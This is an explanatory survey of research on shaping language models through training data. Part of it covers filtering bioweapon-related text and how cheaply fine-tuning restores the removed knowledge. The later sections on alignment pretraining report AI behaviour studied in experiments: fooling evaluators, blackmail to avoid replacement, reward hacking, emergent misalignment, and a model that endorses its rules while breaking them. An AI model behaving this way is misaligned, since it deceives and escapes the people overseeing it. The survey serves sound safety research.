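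Openness has drawbacks that LAION's supporters sometimes understate. A tool that let people search LAION-5B for pictures of themselves also let strangers search for those pictures. Publishing the list helped Stability AI and Runway build models that anyone could download and adapt for abuse. Thiel generally defends open-source software, but he thought a scrape of the whole web should have stayed within research, or at least received far more scrutiny before release. Re-LAION-5B's access form is a step towards the case-by-case access that Peng and colleagues recommend for riskier datasets.

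Auditing a dataset takes money for computing as well as access to the data. The English part of LAION-5B takes up 6.2 terabytes, and Birhane and colleagues audited only samples of it because they could not afford to process it all. They want funders to pay for independent auditors' computing time, since a company's review of its own data carries less weight.

Open datasets also get a worse reputation than closed ones, because only their faults become public. A customer who knows about LAION-5B's faults but nothing about a company's data might conclude that the company's data is cleaner. Thiel suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees, but a company that hosts its own model can block prompts and outputs, so the public may see fewer signs of what is in its training data.

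## Removing dangerous biology from a language model's training text

A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can screen out dangerous questions and answers, but users of an open-weight model run their own copies and can delete any screening software. They can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep models from learning dangerous facts by removing those facts from the training text.

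In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, one on ordinary web text and others on the same text without documents related to biological weapons. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and were far harder to teach it through further training, but they could still use dangerous facts that someone gave them.

### A word list and a classifier

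The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used a proxy instead of real weapons instructions. The proxy was biology that experts consider close to weapons work but harmless in itself. An existing project called WMDP had collected 24,453 such documents and written a multiple-choice test, WMDP-Bio.

A language model extracted key terms from these documents. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary for general readers, reports about 6,000 terms and a training collection of more than 400 million documents. Software flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. Matching words takes little computation, but it cannot distinguish a laboratory protocol from a news report about a flu outbreak. C4's word list had the same weakness and removed pages about medicine and same-sex marriage.

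The team could therefore run a classifier on just the flagged documents. They trained it on 198,184 labelled examples, and it used about 0.83 per cent of the computation that went into training the language model. Running it on every document would have taken roughly ten times as much computation, because the word list flagged fewer than one in ten.

The strong filter did not use the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of the midtraining documents. The weak filter removed the same pretraining documents, but in midtraining it kept the flagged documents that the classifier approved, so it removed only 4.96 per cent.

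### Missed documents and false alarms

Any filter misses some dangerous documents and removes some harmless ones. When dangerous documents are rare, the second mistake can be far more common. Suppose a collection has 100 million documents, of which 0.1 per cent, or 100,000, are dangerous. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the dangerous documents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones would miss 1,000 dangerous documents and remove about 5 million harmless ones.

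| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous documents | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless documents | 4,995,000 | 94,905,000 |

Recall is the share of dangerous documents that the filter removes, here 99 per cent. Precision is the share of removed documents that are dangerous:

precision = 99,000 / (99,000 + 4,995,000) ≈ 1.9%

So about 98 of every 100 discarded documents are harmless, even though the filter correctly keeps 95 per cent of harmless documents. Many of the harmless documents it discards will be about vaccines, crop diseases or hospital hygiene, because these most closely resemble the dangerous ones. A model trained on the remaining text may be less useful to a nurse or a plant scientist.

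A second check can recover most of the harmless documents. Suppose a classifier reviews the 5.1 million flagged documents and restores 90 per cent of the harmless ones to the collection, along with 2 per cent of the dangerous ones by mistake. The filter then discards about 500,000 harmless documents instead of 5 million, but the number of dangerous documents in the collection rises from 1,000 to 2,980. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of these dangerous documents a model needs to read before it learns something dangerous, and nobody knows that number for a large model.

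O'Brien's team chose to remove too much text rather than too little. They expect better classifiers to remove less harmless text, and regard improving the classifiers as ordinary engineering work.

### What the filtered models knew

The team trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, 50 billion of them in midtraining. They stopped there because the unfiltered model had reached 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio, a four-option test where random guessing would score 25 per cent.

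That 50 per cent is weak evidence that the model knows biology, because the team found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. They made two harder versions of the test. For one, they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. For the other, they scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options.

When the filtered models could not compare answers, they did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Filtering did not noticeably reduce scores on tests of common sense, reading or academic subjects other than biology.

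The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. They had another language model rewrite the WMDP documents with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed the rewritten documents into the midtraining data. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that merely sounded like biology helped the models exploit clues in the test questions.

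### How much retraining the filter withstands

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it on the subject that was filtered out. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, typically failed within a few hundred steps of this. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the WMDP documents for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and the filtered models resisted far better than those with circuit breaking. This is the main evidence that filtering prevents knowledge from forming, whereas post-training mostly hides it.

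Filtering also remained effective after harmless fine-tuning. When the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not improve, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A law firm that fine-tunes a filtered model on its contracts would therefore be unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

Running 10,000 steps costs little, however. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing time for someone who already had suitable documents and knew how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien's team concede that computing is cheap but argue that the main obstacle is obtaining the documents. WMDP, which is deliberately harmless, cost more than $200,000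 to produce, including its test questions. A dangerous collection might be much harder to assemble, but the team did not test how large or how good it would have to be.

### Smaller effects at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month, August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They report that filtering cut harmful capability by 33 per cent, measured as accuracy above chance on WMDP questions. Accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, and guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model's lead over chance shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance in general knowledge, science, prose and code did not drop significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy.

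The unfiltered model had so little dangerous knowledge that filtering could not reduce it much. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how filtering would affect a model that could help someone make a weapon. The Anthropic team also did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

The researchers compared six types of classifier and ranked five of them by F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, on harmful and harmless documents written by a language model. Prompting a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, worked best, with a score of 0.96. Running it on the whole training collection was too expensive, so they used a small fine-tuned model, which scored 0.94. When they had the large model recheck what the small one flagged, the language model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one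 trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the filter failed because real web pages differ too much from the invented test documents.

F1 scores can also mislead because they depend on how common dangerous documents are in the test set. The hypothetical filter above would score 0.97 if half the test documents were dangerous, but only 0.04 on the collection of 100 million.

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company reused the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that this filtering was ineffective and conclude that results may depend on the details of the filter. One likely reason is that scientific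 facts appear in many documents, so a model trained on half of a biology dataset can still learn most of its contents. The public descriptions do not give enough detail to check this explanation.

### Filtering words instead of documents

If one paragraph of a long article is dangerous, a filter that accepts or rejects whole documents must either discard the article or keep the paragraph. Even short passages can affect what a model learns. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

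In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while preserving knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version, these tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. The other version, which worked better, replaced them with a blank marker.

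They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared each with unfiltered models trained with less computation. The largest model trained with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods had more effect in larger models, because the unfiltered models' medical knowledge improved faster with size.

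On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance. Their biology scores fell slightly, while their scores in other subjects did not. When asked about bone cysts, one filtered model described them as a type of bacteria. Filtering can therefore lead to users being misled, because a model may still answer questions about a subject it never learned, and users who don't know the subject may believe it.

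Developers would prefer such a model to refuse. Some researchers had worried that a model cannot learn to refuse questions about a subject missing from its training text. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think blanking out tokens made the task easier because the model only had to recognise words it had not learned to use. That model would be less able to tell one forbidden subject from another.

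Filtering became much less effective when the researchers deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, even when this raised its error rate only slightly. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it removes more harmless text and makes the model less capable overall. The researchers also warn that the trend with size could reverse, because a very large model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that a filter misses. Their largest model is far too small to show whether this would happen.

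### Dangerous facts supplied by the user

Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but the model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

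The researchers reply that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model, so the model adds little. But they had designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, so the test measured simple reading. It did not measure whether a filtered model could combine several difficult papers or find the mistake in a failed experiment, the tasks where an amateur would need help most. A model that can search the web can also fetch the missing text itself.

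This weakness can be an advantage for a company that keeps its model private. The company could offer everyone a filtered model and give vetted scientists access to a database of the missing material. Rathi and Radford suggest a variant in which the developer trains a second model on the removed text for trusted users. Either arrangement would give vaccine researchers the knowledge they need, if the company could identify them.

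### Filtering protein models

A protein language model learns from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as a chatbot's model learns from text. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will change a protein, which can help with vaccines but could also help somebody design a more dangerous virus. The models are usually open-weight, and their developers' preferred safeguard is filtering the training data. Maiwald and colleagues note that Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) and that ESM3-open's developers excluded many viral proteins.

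Maiwald's team, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well this safeguard lasts. They trained ESM-2 models, an older design, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins. As in Rathi and Radford's experiment, filtering had more effect in larger models. Among the unfiltered models, the largest was much better than the smallest at predicting mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models improved with size by only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but by 99 per cent as much on other proteins.

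Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. The computing time cost less than $80 for the largest model and much less for the smaller ones. This excludes the cost of finding the data, which is reasonable here because most viral sequences are public. An attacker who wanted to restore a chatbot's knowledge of weapons would have more trouble finding the text.

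The effect of filtering also varied widely between virus families. It reduced the largest model's performance mostly on one family, the retroviruses, and barely changed its predictions of mutations for some others. A developer who reports only the average effect could therefore give a false impression of safety. None of the tests measured whether a model could help cause harm.

One result supports restricting access to data. When the researchers removed only some viral families from the training data, performance fell mainly on those families, which suggests that a model needs sequences from a family to perform well on it. If scientists restricted access to new data on the most dangerous viruses, attackers would find it harder to restore what a filter had removed. This would not work for sequences that are already public.

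### DETER: training against the removed text

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, described a way to use the dangerous text that filtering removes. They also used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous biology, and removed the most medical documents until they had cut 20 per cent of the training tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most strongly medical of the removed documents. This reversed step makes the text less probable under the model, where an ordinary step would make it more probable.

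They measured resistance by how many tokens of medical text a model needed in fine-tuning before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives these numbers in millions. The unlearning method, RMU, disrupts a model's processing of medical text after pretraining. Here the researchers applied it to the model trained on filtered documents.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | DETER |
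|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, DETER required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering alone. General performance hardly changed. Performance in biology, the most closely related subject, fell somewhat more than under document filtering but less than under token filtering or unlearning.

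Two million tokens is only about a shelf of books, or about 0.01 per cent of the text the largest model was trained on in pretraining. Every method failed within the amount of fine-tuning that the researchers allowed. These figures are not directly comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can get better at predicting medical text by learning its vocabulary and style before learning many facts. When Glarou and Jaggi used medical questions instead, DETER still did better than document filtering at the end of the fine-tuning, but token filtering had caught up with it.

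The table also somewhat weakens the case for token filtering. Rathi and Radford's largest models needed about nine times as much fine-tuning after tokens were blanked out as after document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi's models, which were smaller and used different settings, needed only twice as much. Both teams tested the methods on medical knowledge, so neither result shows how they would perform on weapons knowledge in a model hundreds of times larger.

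### Which harms filtering suits

Filtering works best when a harm depends on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. A model cannot easily guess the details of a laboratory technique, so removing the documents that describe it leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such knowledge with propensities, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as insulting people or complying with harmful requests. Insults need only ordinary words, which a model learns from all its text.

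In two studies, developers removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from the training data. After safety training, the models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data, perhaps because a model needs some experience of abuse to recognise it. Deceptiveness, like toxicity, is a propensity rather than a body of knowledge, so success with filtering biology is weak evidence that filtering text about AI systems that deceive people would work.

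Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for very narrow topics. They leave computer security as an open question, since a filter would remove knowledge that both attackers and defenders use. Filtering is also poorly suited to cases where a model can assemble the harmful ability from harmless parts, as early versions of Stable Diffusion could by combining ordinary photographs of children with legal pornography.

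### What developers report

Many developers filter their pretraining data for harmful content, but few describe the filters in enough detail for others to judge them. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed several companies' statements in 2025 and found that none precisely explained what the company had removed, how, how much, or how it had checked the result. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, attributed the lack of detail to competition and fear of copyright claims. She said the companies could afford such experiments but "are incredibly secretive".

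Filtering can mean removing text other than dangerous biology. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from the pretraining data, but left "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future filtering. This description gives no reason to think that Beam has the kind of gap in its knowledge that O'Brien's team created. The company relies on safety training to make the model refuse harmful requests, and rates the model's biological weapons risk as limited compared with similar open-weight models.

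O'Brien has since warned that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution even though attackers can still fine-tune a model or give it the missing text. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve, and wants developers of open-weight models to invest in tamper-resistant methods now.

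## Changing what a language model reads about AI

Filtering training text can keep a model from learning facts about biology, but it is less clear whether changing the text can change how a model tends to behave. AI safety researchers worry most about tendencies such as hiding aims, gathering power and resisting people who try to switch the model off. The web contains many descriptions of AI systems doing these things, from films and novels as well as the researchers' own papers.

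Turner (2025) argued in *Self fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that text about treacherous AI could help cause the behaviour it describes. A pretrained model continues a text in ways its training data makes likely. If most of the AI systems in that data are treacherous, a model prompted to act as an AI assistant may play a treacherous one. Turner calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. A system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, describes the idea as still "pretty hypothetical".

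Some readers of Turner's post worried that people would use it to blame those who warn about AI. Turner added a note advising developers to change their training data and telling pessimists to keep speaking, since their silence would hardly matter among trillions of other tokens. Another reader objected that a very capable AI would discover the uses of deception even if its training data never mentioned them. Turner replied that the argument was about what a model is inclined to do, regardless of what it knows. This is a good answer for today's models, but the reader also doubted that early inclinations would matter much after an AI had redesigned itself many times.

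### Four models trained on different text about AI

Earlier experiments had fine-tuned existing models on documents about AI misbehaviour. Turner wanted somebody to mix such text into pretraining instead, and Tice, Radmard and colleagues did so in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text. For the filtered model, software removed every document that contained a term such as "OpenAI", "large language model" or "HAL 9000" (the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*), or that contained both a word like "robot" and one like "kills". The filter removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text, and the team repeated some of the remaining documents to make up the difference. The other two models learned from unfiltered text plus invented documents, about 1 per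 cent of the total, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The team tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the goals the developers specified, or make it loyal to the AI's own values while fooling the people who evaluate it. The second option counts as misaligned.

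Other language models wrote the invented documents, which took forms such as news articles, lectures, research papers and film plots. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, they wrote about 2,800 documents with the good choice and about 2,800 with the bad one. They wrote none for the 1,503 textbook questions, so those questions test whether the effect extends to situations the documents did not cover.

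The table shows how often each model made the misaligned choice. The last two columns are for models that had been through post-training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Model | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
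| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Bad examples added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Good examples added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Before post-training, good examples reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent on the article questions and from 40 to 6 per cent on the textbook questions. Filtering helped less. Bad examples raised the rate to 51 per cent on the article questions but did not change it on the textbook questions.

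All four models went through the same post-training, and the one trained on good examples kept its lead. Post-training did not improve it further, perhaps because the safety examples in that stage mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples ended up better than the unfiltered one.

The timing of the documents also mattered. In a further experiment, Tice and colleagues gave the unfiltered model a short extra stage of training that contained 500 million tokens of the invented documents, about a tenth of the original amount. Good examples cut misaligned choices on the article questions to 0.9 per cent, and the rate was 9.4 per cent after post-training. Bad examples raised the rate to 73.5 per cent, and this time the harm lasted, with a rate of 42.6 per cent after post-training. A developer could therefore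 apply the method to an existing model without repeating pretraining.

The good examples reduced general ability. The average score on seven standard tests fell from 49 to 45 per cent when the documents appeared throughout training, and to 47 per cent when they appeared only late. The team call this drop minimal, but scores on two tests, one of everyday physical reasoning and one of school science, fell by 11 points when the documents appeared throughout. Instruction-following did not get worse. Bad examples lowered the average almost as much, to 46 per cent, so the drop probably comes from disturbing a carefully tuned mixture of text. The team trained each model only once, at about $35,000 a time, so they cannot tell how much the scores would vary by chance.

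### Why adding good text beat removing bad text

Filtering removes descriptions of bad behaviour but adds no examples of good behaviour. The filtered model had read almost nothing about AI systems in dangerous situations. Its answers on personality tests were closer to random than the other models' answers, which suggests that it had learned little about how an AI system behaves. The word list also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, because the team preferred to delete too much rather than too little.

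The good documents contained both an answer and a reason for it. In many of them, the AI considers the misaligned action, explains what is wrong with it and decides against it.

Filtering added little once a model had good examples. Before post-training, models made misaligned choices 4 per cent of the time with both methods and 9 per cent with good examples alone. After post-training, the figures were 7 per cent with both and 9 per cent with good examples alone. This is convenient for developers, because filtering would remove nearly a tenth of their data, including much that is useful.

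Tice's team also tried adding fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and loyal AI companion, but it worked far less well than the documents written around dangerous choices. The team suspect that this is because most of a story is plot and scenery, or because a small model cannot apply a story's lesson to a question about deceiving its evaluators. If fiction about friendly AI has so little effect, fiction about villainous AI may not have much either, although a larger model might learn more from both.

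### What the test questions can show

The good documents may also have worked because they resembled the test. The team wrote them around the article questions, so a model could do well on those questions by recalling what the AI did in a similar story. The textbook questions are a better check, but only a partial one, because the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format and about the same dangers. A model that has learned to always choose the selfless answer will therefore do well on both.

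Each question has two options, so a model that guesses will make the misaligned choice half the time, which is close to the rates of 45 and 51 per cent. The unfiltered model was also the most likely to pick an option because of its position, and averaging over both orders pushes such a model towards 50 per cent. Part of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models may therefore reflect how well they handled the format. Guessing cannot explain the rate of 9 per cent, or the 73.5 per cent that late bad examples produced, so this objection does not overturn the main finding.

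There is some evidence that the questions measure more than test-taking. The models made misaligned choices substantially more often after the team fine-tuned them on harmful advice about health, money and sport, which is known to make models misbehave in many other areas.

Ordinary training can also produce good scores. The team tested two existing open-weight models of about the same size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, with the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. OLMo 2 made the misaligned choice on 7.7 per cent of the article questions and OLMo 3 on 13.3 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for the model with good examples. These models differ from Tice's in many ways, so the comparison does not show what caused their scores or whether the invented documents would add anything to a more thorough training process.

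The models were also too small to carry out long tasks, use tools or deceive anyone very skillfully. The questions measure which action a model predicts an AI assistant will take. A larger system might choose the honest option when answering them and still cheat when working on its own.

### Follow-ups with larger models and more training

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested this on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's good documents, one on 230,000 of the bad documents and one on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have obscured the effect.

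On Tice's own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though their scores were much closer together and they made far fewer misaligned choices. That order did not hold in more realistic conversations. The copy with good documents and the copy with bad documents scored about the same on most of the tests, and both did at least as well as the copy with neither. The copy with good documents did better on a test of whether a model would blackmail somebody to avoid replacement, while the one with bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. The copies did not differ significantly overall when they worked as agents, for example on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating.

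If bad examples help as much as good ones, the model is probably not copying a character from the documents. OpenAI suggests that both kinds make alignment failures more noticeable to the model, which may help it learn good behaviour in later training. The result is strong evidence against expecting Tice's documents to make a commercial agent safe. It is weaker evidence about other documents, and OpenAI remains interested in the general approach.

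*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026), from the London nonprofit Arcadia Impact, examines more closely how later training can undo the effect. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter that shares work out fairly, or pick the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so this stage favoured neither motive.

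When the researchers later made the model choose between fairness and profit, it followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. The documents had therefore determined a choice that fine-tuning left open. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the clerk chose profit over fairness, the charter model's rate fell from 90 to 13 per cent. It still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so an evaluator who only talked to it would have missed the change.

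Developers also want the documents to teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates. Baines and colleagues tested this with a charter of seven rules, using fine-tuning examples that showed only five of them. The model followed the other two in 53 per cent of cases if it had read about the charter and in 19 per cent if it had not. For a smaller model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The benefit shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing anybody following them. This is a serious limitation because developers most need the method for situations they cannot demonstrate.

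The invented world is simple, and the researchers ran most versions of the experiment only once. A real company's rules would also draw on ideas about fairness and honesty that appear throughout pretraining data, which may make them harder to override than the experiment's charter for imaginary ships. But real fine-tuning sets have millions of examples, and it would be difficult to keep the share that conflicts with the intended motive below one in fifty.

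Later training on unrelated material can remove a value that a model has recently learned. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 documents linking AI systems with compassion for animals. It scored 77 per cent on their test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following. The original comparison favoured the documents because they contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers.

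Researchers at Anthropic midtrained a model on 41 million tokens of documents about its intended rules, then fine-tuned it on examples of good behaviour. On tests of misbehaviour by AI agents, this combination did better than fine-tuning alone at every scale they tried, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Baines and colleagues also cite Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026), in which training on documents about the company's constitution for its model improved agents' behaviour. The improvement could survive reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and receives rewards for the ones that succeed.

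These results fit together fairly well if documents mainly influence how a model interprets its later training. The documents help when later examples agree with them or leave the motive open, as in Anthropic's experiments and the first version of the shipping task. They give little protection when later examples reward something else.

An experiment on reward hacking supports this reading. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task, for instance by making a program stop before tests can expose its errors. Models that learn to do this can also misbehave in other ways. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this wider misbehaviour by first training a 70-billion-parameter model on 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it when challenged. But after learning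 to hack rewards, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents.

An instruction during reinforcement learning that hacking was acceptable in this case did prevent the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad character. They also found that a model's stated opinions poorly predicted how further training would change it.

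### Explaining harmful text instead of removing it

Developers face the same choice between adding and removing text when they deal with other harmful material, such as abuse or instructions for crimes. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025) tried to keep the information in such text while changing its effect. Software rewrote harmful passages to explain why the behaviour was dangerous, and turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. It also inserted a warning marker into harmful text. Once a model has learned to predict this marker, a program can screen the model's output by dropping any draft after which the model predicts the marker.

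In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They used only safe text until they added the rewritten passages and refusals, which they did at the start, after 20 per cent of training, after 60 per cent, or not at all. The model that never received these additions resembles one trained on filtered data.

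Before post-training, the model that saw only safe text was the most likely to complete harmful requests. Starting after 20 or 60 per cent worked best with ordinary text generation. Starting immediately worked best when a program used the warning markers to drop unsafe drafts, and also made harmful and harmless text easier to tell apart in the model's internal activity. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on mathematics, which can accidentally weaken safety training, the early starts (at 0 or 20 per cent) preserved safety best.

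Sam and colleagues did not find that early starts harmed general ability. A model that starts later also sees fewer rewritten documents, so their results do not completely isolate the effect of timing. But they support the same main conclusion as Tice's results, that a model trained only on clean text is not the safest one.

In 2025, Kenneth Li and colleagues similarly found that including some toxic text in pretraining made toxicity easier to remove later. A model that has seen enough toxic text can represent it as a distinct kind of text, which later training can then suppress. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may explain why their model with bad examples improved so much in post-training. The explanation is incomplete, because adding bad examples late still left their model worse off.

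Rewriting also has limits, because a model can combine harmless statements into a harmful answer. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Safe Data* with an invented world of drugs and their effects. "Drug B causes heart failure" counted as harmless, since patients need to know about side effects, but naming drug B to somebody who wants to cause heart failure counted as harmful. The researchers removed every harmful statement from a small model's training data and taught the model to refuse harmful requests. When they wrote the start of its answer, the model still named the right drug 30.6 per cent of the time, and 43.2 per cent after harmless fine-tuning. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings instead of removing them raised these figures to 43.0 and 62.0 per cent.

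Removing every mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated the problem, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent. The researchers had more success inserting a short label after each passage of training text, marking it as safe or unsafe. The model learned to produce these labels as it wrote and to stop after an unsafe one. It gave harmful answers in 7.6 per cent of attacks of the first kind and 2.2 per cent of the second, without losing accuracy. In attacks on larger models trained on real web text, the method also beat the *Safety Pretraining* model, although the two also differed in their post-training.

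### Small datasets that change behaviour widely

A far smaller dataset can later undo what a developer does in pretraining. In the best-known example, called emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on code with security flaws that the assistant did not mention. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including support for rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Training on a narrow kind of harm seems to push a model towards a generally harmful character, perhaps because general harmfulness is easier to learn than harmfulness confined to one subject.

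In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect spreads. They made 12 datasets of 4,100 training examples each by combining three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). A model fine-tuned on one dataset usually misbehaved most on the same task, even when the topic was different. A developer who fine-tunes a model to give financial advice should therefore test its medical advice as well as its other work on finance.

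In the same experiments, fine-tuning on good answers from almost any of the 12 combinations reduced the misbehaviour to nearly zero, even when the topic and task differed from those that had caused it. Good behaviour learned through reinforcement learning can also spread. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests, including some outside the subjects used in training.

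Good documents in pretraining did not protect against emergent misalignment. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on bad advice, all four became broadly misaligned. The effect of the good documents had lasted through 728 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and computer code, so the content of the later data seems to matter more than the amount.

Checking fine-tuning data for harmful content will catch bad medical advice, but some damaging datasets contain nothing objectionable. In a 2026 podcast interview with Qureshi, Owain Evans, whose team studies emergent misalignment, described a dataset of harmless-looking facts about one person's tastes, such as a favourite soup and composer. The tastes were Hitler's, and the model fine-tuned on them made the connection and began to identify as him.

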